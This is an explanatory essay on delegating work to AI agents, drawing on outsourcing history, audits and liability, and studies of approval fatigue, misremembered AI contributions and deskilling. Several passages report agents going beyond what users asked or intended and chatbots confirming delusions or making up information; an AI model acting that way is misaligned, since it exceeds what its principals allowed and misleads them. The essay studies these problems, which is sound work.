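Boeing's 787 Dreamliner is a more direct test. Boeing had long bought parts from other firms, but usually gave them detailed blueprints. For the 787, Columbia Journalism Review reports, it gave suppliers looser specifications and had them draw their own blueprints. Some suppliers passed the engineering on to subcontractors. At least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract, according to a report reposted by Crooks and Liars, though that detail comes from Airbus, Boeing's main rival.

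Some of the pieces didn't fit together, and some suppliers couldn't keep up with the schedule. Spinellis writes that the programme ended up nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. "We went too much with outsourcing," said Jim Albaugh, then head of Boeing's airliner division, in an interview quoted by Daily Kos. Boeing took some of the work back, in part by buying a supplier's factory in South Carolina in 2009. CALCE, a university research centre, reports in its summary of a later study, *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX*, that relying on outside firms strained Boeing's ability to oversee quality.

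Boeing still had at least some of the knowledge it needed to judge its suppliers, but failed to act on it. It employed thousands of engineers, and one of them, Hart-Smith, had foreseen the trouble. His *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), a paper for an internal Boeing symposium, challenged the belief that a company can always raise its profits by outsourcing more of its work. The Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* reports that he expected too much outsourcing to raise Boeing's costs and send the profits to its subcontractors. Cohen and Levinthal's theory allows for this failure, since they say that a firm's absorptive capacity also depends on how well knowledge travels inside it.

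The 787 also had a largely composite body and an unusual electrical system, so outsourcing was not the only new thing about it. Airbus's A380 ran about two years late as well, and a main cause was that Airbus's own factories in Germany and France had used incompatible versions of their design software. *What went wrong at Boeing* (Denning, 2013) blames outsourcing for the battery fires that grounded the 787 in 2013. The battery did come from a supplier's subcontractor, but American investigators also faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the aviation regulator for missing the flaw. The 787 is good evidence that outsourcing design makes a supplier's mistakes harder to find and fix, but weaker evidence about how much of the delay outsourcing caused.

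The US Coast Guard went further and also outsourced the task of judging contractors. In 2002, it needed to replace its ageing ships and aircraft but thought it had too few people to manage such a large programme. It hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to decide what it needed and to oversee the work, much of which went to those two companies. One of the first jobs was to lengthen some old patrol boats. Their hulls buckled, and in 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight converted boats from service after spending nearly $100 million on them.

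The next year the head of the Coast Guard said that the service had relied too much on contractors to do the government's work and would run the programme itself. It had the legal right to do so, but it lacked the staff. In 2009 congressional auditors found that it was still short of qualified people.

Spinellis recommends that an organisation that outsources work keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge its quality and replace the supplier. He thinks the same rule should apply to AI agents. He does not oppose delegating to them, and compares much of the resistance to the moral panics over novels and comic books. But he warns that companies train their future experts by giving junior employees work. If agents do that work instead, a company may save money for ten years and then find that nobody is left who can tell whether the agents are doing it well.

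### Protections that might carry over to AI agents

Societies responded to unreliable delegates with legal duties, audits, boards and liability. These measures worked unevenly, and each depends on something about people or companies that may not be true of AI.

English and American courts hold a person who acts for someone else to duties of loyalty, care and disclosure. Loyalty is the strictest. In a 1726 English case, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him give up the lease and his profits, even though the child could not have had the lease. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove that the trustee meant harm or that the child lost anything. The duty of care is much weaker in practice, at least for company directors. American courts seldom second-guess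 a decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information, since an unlucky decision can look careless in hindsight.

An AI agent can't owe these duties in the usual sense, because it has no property for a court to take. But lawmakers could place a duty of loyalty on the company that supplies it, which might, for example, forbid the company from taking commission from a shop that the agent recommends. The duty of disclosure, which requires delegates to tell their principals what the principals would want to know, could become a design requirement. The charity treasurer's agent could meet it by listing each month the gifts whose purpose it had to guess, and she would then learn that it had been deciding which gifts were restricted.

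The economist Benjamin Olken found good evidence that audits work in an experiment on more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads to estimate what the materials had really cost, and compared this with what the villages had reported. Roughly 28% of spending was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of a government audit. In villages that knew an audit was certain, the share was about eight percentage points lower. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money made little difference on average. It reduced cheating on wages, which villagers could check for themselves and had a personal stake in, but not on materials.

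Audits fail more often when the auditor depends on the company or when a fraud is well hidden. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding enormous debts. In the fraud examiners' 2024 report, outside audits had exposed only 3% of the cases. That figure leaves out frauds that people never attempted because they expected an audit, and the Indonesian experiment suggests there may be many.

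An auditor can test an AI agent in ways she could not test a manager. She can give it the same invoice a hundred times with small changes and see which ones alter its decision. However, her findings may no longer hold once the supplier replaces the model, and an auditor paid by the supplier may be as reluctant to find fault as Arthur Andersen was.

Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that large organisations survive partly because the people who propose and carry out decisions are separate from those who approve them and monitor the results. Boards of directors are one example of this separation. Barings, a British bank more than 200 years old, collapsed in 1995 because its Singapore office lacked it. Nick Leeson ran both the trading there and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses. But separation only helps if the people who give approval use their power. Enron's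 distinguished board set aside the company's own rules on conflicts of interest so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company.

This protection carries over to AI fairly easily. The treasurer can let one agent prepare payments and require a human trustee to release them, or she can give the agent access to an account that never holds more than £500. Other ordinary management practices also seem to carry over. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe how the AI company Anthropic got better research from teams of AI agents by giving each one a clear objective, a description of the expected output, and boundaries. The protection is weakest when agents work quickly. A board may consider a dozen large decisions in a meeting, but an agent can make thousands of changes in an afternoon, and a trustee who has to approve them all will soon stop reading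 them. Using a second AI agent as the approver avoids this, but if both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

Liability gives the people in charge a reason to use the other protections. It can fail when a company does harm but no individual in it has done anything bad enough to be guilty. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the manslaughter case against it failed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty. Britain changed the law in 2007 to let courts convict an organisation for gross failures in how its senior managers run it. Most convictions since then have been of small firms, where it is easier to connect the managers with what went wrong.

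List expects similar gaps in responsibility with AI, when a system does harm although everyone who built and used it was reasonably careful. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can itself reason morally, or if a person or company has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first condition is too demanding for current engineering and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that agreements to accept liability fill the gap only if there is already good reason to hold the group responsible. This second objection may matter more to philosophers than to victims, who mainly need someone who can afford to compensate them.

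Companies could be made to pay because they own property. An AI agent owns nothing, so the money has to come from its supplier or its user, and at present their contract often decides which. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer has paid in the past year. If the treasurer's agent costs £20 a month and spends a £5,000 restricted gift on the electricity bill, the charity might recover £240, and the trustees would have to find the rest.

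## Why people misjudge how much the AI did

Audits, approvals and liability help a principal more if she knows what she handed over. The charity treasurer won't hold her agent's supplier responsible for a decision she thinks she made herself. She would rarely make that mistake with a bookkeeper, whom she remembers as another person. An AI's suggestions are easier to mistake for her own work because they appear on the same screen as her typing, and she can edit them until they sound like her.

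People can misjudge how much an AI did when they forget which parts it did, mistake its ability for their own, or don't notice that it now does more than they first asked.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people in Britain and the United States to list five short ideas for tackling each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence explaining each idea. Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and had to paste in its words. The software blocked pasting for the rest.

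About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had come from them or the chatbot, and then which of the two had written the sentence.

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
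| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea claimed the idea as their own about three times in five. They were less accurate about whose idea it was than if they had guessed at random, which would have been right 50% of the time.

Zindulka and colleagues report that when people put an AI's idea in their own words, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than in all-human work. Accuracy fell by 55 percentage points, from 92.4% to 37.7%, so the 95% figure is easy to misread. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they fell from about 12 to 1 (92.4/7.6) to about 0.6 to 1 (37.7/62.3). When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds fell by 86% and accuracy by 28 points. Odds can make a small change look dramatic when accuracy starts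 near 100%. For example, a barely noticeable drop from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds.

Psychologists explain such mistakes with a theory of source monitoring. According to the theory, people work out where a memory came from using clues in the memory, such as the look of a page or the effort of thinking something up, rather than from a stored label. If those clues are weak, they go by how familiar or easy the thing feels. Someone who puts effort into writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea may later remember the effort and credit herself with the idea too. The same thing happens without AI. In an older experiment, people who alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out an experimenter's material later mixed up a large share of what they had solved and what they had copied.

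The test's design may explain part of the result, because people saw only the sentences. Someone who recognised her own prose had some reason to guess that the idea was hers too. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest, slightly favouring themselves as the source.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the two mixed cases, they rated their confidence about the idea at around 80 out of 100, and were no surer when they were right than when they were wrong. Over the whole test, they overestimated their own scores for ideas by 12% on average, so someone with 50 right answers would have expected about 56.

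People probably remember more about work that matters to them than about sentences they wrote for a paid study. But the treasurer makes hundreds of small entries and may have to explain one nine months later. If a trustee asks why the June garden donation is under restricted funds, the treasurer may defend the agent's decision as her own. She would then have no reason to suspect that the agent classified thirty other gifts the same way.

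### Taking the AI's ability for one's own

In the experiments by Fisher and by Ward, people who had just searched the web overestimated how much they knew without it. A chatbot supplies reasoning as well as facts, so its users could also overestimate how well they reason on their own.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people in three experiments with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

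In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when its advice was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and its advice was wrong, they followed it four times in five, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

The four-in-five figure makes the harm look larger than it was, since many people would have reached the same wrong answers unaided. People working alone scored 45.8. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered that score by about 14 points, and access to a right one raised it by about 25. If the chatbot is right a fraction q of the time, a user's expected score on these figures is 31.5 + 39.5q, which is higher than the score for working alone once q is above 0.36. Today's chatbots rarely miss questions of this kind, so people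 who follow them on these mostly do well.

More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence almost 12 points higher than people without it (77.0 against 65.3 out of 100), but their accuracy was only about five percentage points higher, averaged over right and wrong advice. Those who had received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Even so, being confident in an answer is different from being confident in oneself. A participant who felt sure because she trusted ChatGPT had misjudged the chatbot, but may have judged her own reasoning accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes two studies that give better evidence that people credit themselves with what they got from the AI. Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. With AI,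 people scored about three points above the norm, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

People can also lose track of what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose an AI model that nearly always got these details wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The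 effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do above search results. Newer models got most of the films right, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often AI misleads people. But they do show that few people who have an answer in front of them ask whether they know enough to give one.

People who misjudge what an AI contributed can also misjudge how much time it saved. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. In the 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 programmers. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, though the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

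The slowdown did not reappear in the second trial, which began in August 2025. Programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Each result is also consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thinks both probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

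It is unclear whether people have become better at judging the benefit. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in METR's 2025 study had been.

### Approving a little more each time

Suppose a charity treasurer's AI agent only sorts transactions in January. In February it asks to search her email for missing receipts, and in April to reply to suppliers who send the wrong invoice. In June it asks to move money between accounts so that a bill will clear. Each request is sensible, and she approves them all. By the summer the agent handles most of the charity's correspondence about money. She would have refused this arrangement if anyone had proposed it all at once.

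Approval requests are supposed to keep the user informed, but answering them is tiring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them. After fifty harmless requests, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time, and a harmful one may look just like the rest.

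Even an alert reader would learn very little from some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, someone who approves running a setup script has approved whatever code it contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, people had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because it would otherwise have made hundreds of requests in a session.

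Even careful people approve an AI agent's actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So did 67% of the less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code doesn't make up for this, because an agent can delete a file or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Programmers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents approved actions without a close look more often than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). These figures come from volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but people seldom overstate how careless they are.

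Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This is weak evidence that they approve requests without checking them, because perhaps that many requests should be approved.

### Carelessness or experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what people do as they get used to an agent. It draws on usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks before it acts. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more. New users stopped the agent during about 5% of its turns, and experienced ones during about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

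Anthropic sees this as a sensible change of method. Beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Some evidence supports this view. Among Anthropic's own employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In a separate sample of actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

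The same records also fit a less flattering explanation, that people get tired of checking. A user who approves each step can object by refusing a request. Once she turns the requests off, she can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if she objects less often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

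Usage records can't settle this, because they show what users stopped but not what users missed. The favourable account is plausible for programming, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. It is less plausible for the treasurer, who has no quick way to check whether her agent gave a donor the right impression.

Even a vigilant user may not notice that she has handed over more, because watching for trouble reveals only what goes badly. If the agent starts answering donors and does it well, nothing prompts her to step in. About half of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervene when an agent changes more than they asked. This suggests that people catch many unwanted additions, though they are less likely to catch the ones they would have liked.

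Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They point out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. The treasurer let her agent search her email for receipts, but the same permission covers a trustee's message about his illness, which she never meant it to read. The researchers also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Otherwise, a product that learns from the treasurer's approvals could widen the agent's powers because she was tired when she approved its requests.

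### Handing over decisions in conversation

People can also delegate more to an AI without it ever asking for permission. For example, someone asks a chatbot to soften the tone of a message to her boyfriend. The next week she asks it what to say, and later whether she should stay with him.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for patterns like this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leaves the user with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really hers, or actions that don't fit her values. Since a transcript seldom shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A user who asks Claude to script every message to her partner creates that potential, but by this definition she isn't disempowered if the messages express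 what she wants to say.

The most common kind of severe potential, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over decisions and actions across much of their lives were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

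Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, for instance by acting on a conspiracy theory. In 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

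An AI model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Still, the low rates suggest that most people use a chatbot without giving up decisions they care about. Even a rate of one in 1,300 would affect many people, since it comes to about 76,000 conversations a day if there are 100 million in total.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average, so they can't rely on dissatisfaction as a warning sign. The share of rated conversations with this potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though one possible reason is a change in who leaves ratings.

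### Remedies that people have tried

Rewards and quick feedback help people reject an AI's wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants. They also followed its right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But regular users of the chatbot still scored about 44 points lower when it was wrong than when it was right. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, money alone raised accuracy with AI only from 10% to 17%, so feedback may explain much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's. The treasurer lacks that feedback, since she learns that a gift is under the wrong heading only if the donor complains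 or an examiner notices.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ward similarly found that people who wrote down an answer before searching had a more realistic view of what they knew. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, such measures reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of them failed in a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Koch describes an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

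A written record is the natural remedy for forgotten contributions. The writing tool HaLLMark keeps a history of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb marks human and AI ideas in different colours on a diagram. Zindulka and colleagues measured memory without such records, so their results show why a record might be useful but not how well it works. A record also helps only people who look at it, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, just 20% of programmers said they logged or audited what their agents did. Programmers who reviewed the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve risky actions without reading them, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

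Standing rules seem a promising way to stop a delegation from growing, since a person can set them once, while fresh. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them on 113 people without a software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, and another left the decisions to an AI reviewer. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

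The rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points below individual approval and about 15 points below the AI reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They usually said yes when asked, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some may have welcomed the extra help, but they had not planned to hand over any of these tasks.

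## Whether delegated skills are lost, and which losses matter

People who hand over more work than they meant to also practise less than they think. If an agent has sorted every donation for the charity treasurer for two years, she may still think she keeps the books, though she hasn't decided a difficult case in that time. She may have lost some skill, which may or may not matter.

### The irony of automation

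In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can weaken the skills it depends on. She wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control of temperatures, pressures and flows.

Engineers automate a plant partly because they think human operators are slow and make mistakes. They begin with routine work, which is the easiest to program, and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge as calling what is left "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator mostly watches the computer and takes over when it can't handle a situation.

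That tends to happen in unusual conditions, so the operator now gets only the hard cases, without the easy ones that used to prepare her for them. An experienced operator can raise a temperature smoothly with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. The experienced operator learned to do this by adjusting temperatures every day. Bainbridge argued that after some years of only watching, she may be a beginner again. She also has to work out what has gone wrong, using knowledge of the plant that she has rarely needed. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to controlling, and she has little time in an emergency.

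Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because the operator takes over less often and so gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to language models. Companies ask employees to check a model's output because it sometimes contains fabrications, but an employee who only checks may lose the experience that made her good at checking.

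Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her day had run plants by hand before the computers arrived, and that later ones would not have. The treasurer kept books for years before she got her agent. Her skill can fade, but she could probably recover it faster than she first learned it. Her successor may never have kept books and would have no skill to recover. Researchers have to study fading by testing skilled people before and after they start using a tool, and failure to learn by comparing learners who have the tool with learners who don't.

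### Skills that fade

Autopilots have done most of airline pilots' flying for decades, which makes pilots an obvious group to test for lost skills. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

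This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate. The experiment can't show how much anyone had lost, because it included only 16 pilots and had no record of how well each had flown years earlier. But it suggests that people who stop doing a job may keep the physical skills and lose the habit of thinking ahead. Routine knowledge can be lost too. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than ten years. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several ordinary tasks.

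The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience at four Polish clinics that had bought software to point out such growths. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they used the software on some days but not others, and on the days without it they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

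The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free time to see people from their waiting lists, doing almost twice as many examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also points out that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

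Another of the study's results supports this doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would fall both with and without the software. However, the difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance.

If the software did cause the decline, the more likely reason is that the doctors had got used to help and looked less carefully on the days they didn't have it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when such software was running. Lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because the doctors still did 648 examinations without the software in three months, not many fewer than before. Doctors can start looking carefully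 again much sooner than they can relearn a forgotten skill.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-authored both this study and the Polish one. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

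| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the data rule out a decline as large as the Polish estimate, though not a smaller one. The result for the others is harder to interpret. They had about 17 months' more experience by the last phase and might have improved without AI, so an unchanged result could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

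Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. It is too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills.

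### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is better, because researchers can randomly choose which learners get to use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The half with the assistant averaged 50%, and the other half averaged 67%.

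The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

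| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

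People who asked the AI for explanations learned about as much as people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and participants weren't assigned to them. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and remember more. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what people would have known after using the library for a month.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested two kinds of AI on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The experiment covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead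 of answers.

In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) reports that pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher on practice problems than the textbook group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On an exam that everyone then took without help, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both programs helped pupils learn. The experiment took place at one school in 2023, and it doesn't show what happens to pupils who use AI for years.

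A much larger study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), looked for similar effects outside an experiment, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and move a graph on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. In supervised tests, the time per question did not change, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

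The students also seem to have learned less. In supervised college placement tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60% chance of a right answer to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, and their figures for study time and test results come from different groups of students. They argue that only AI can explain why results got worse under supervision and better without it. But the improvement may only show that students consult chatbots during unsupervised tests. The decline under supervision could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would lower scores more on word problems than on graphs. AI is still a likely cause of at least part of the decline, since Bastani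 and colleagues found the same pattern when they assigned AI at random.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves AI is eroding learning across whole societies. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small numbers of people. AI companies have records of the work millions of people did, but not of what they learned from it.

### People who keep what they learn

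Some workers have learned from an AI and kept at least part of what they learned. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI to suggest replies during live conversations. With the AI, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most. When the AI went down, workers who had been using it kept some of the improvement. Less experienced workers had also started to communicate more like the company's best workers.

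The outages are weaker evidence than a test months after the company had removed the AI would be, but they show that ready-made answers don't always prevent learning. Tsipursky suggests that the outcome depends on feedback. A support worker reads a suggestion, changes it, sees how the customer reacts, and then does the same with the next customer, whereas a pupil can copy a solution without thinking about it further. The kind of answer may also matter. A good reply to an angry customer is an example of the skill the worker needs to learn, but "x = 7" doesn't show a pupil how to solve the equation.

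Many programmers also say that AI has taught them things. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some described skills they had learned with its help. People are poor judges of how AI affects them, though. Programmers in a METR study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Being able to do something with AI also doesn't mean being able to do it alone. Even so, a programmer who would never have tried to build a phone app without AI has not lost the skill of building one.

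### The calculator argument

Many people think worries about lost skills are overdone because earlier worries about calculators were. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who use calculators get worse at arithmetic by hand.
2. This costs them little, because calculators are reliable and nearly always available, and the time they save can go to more interesting mathematics.
3. AI does for writing, programming and bookkeeping what calculators did for arithmetic.
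4. So losing those skills will cost people little too.

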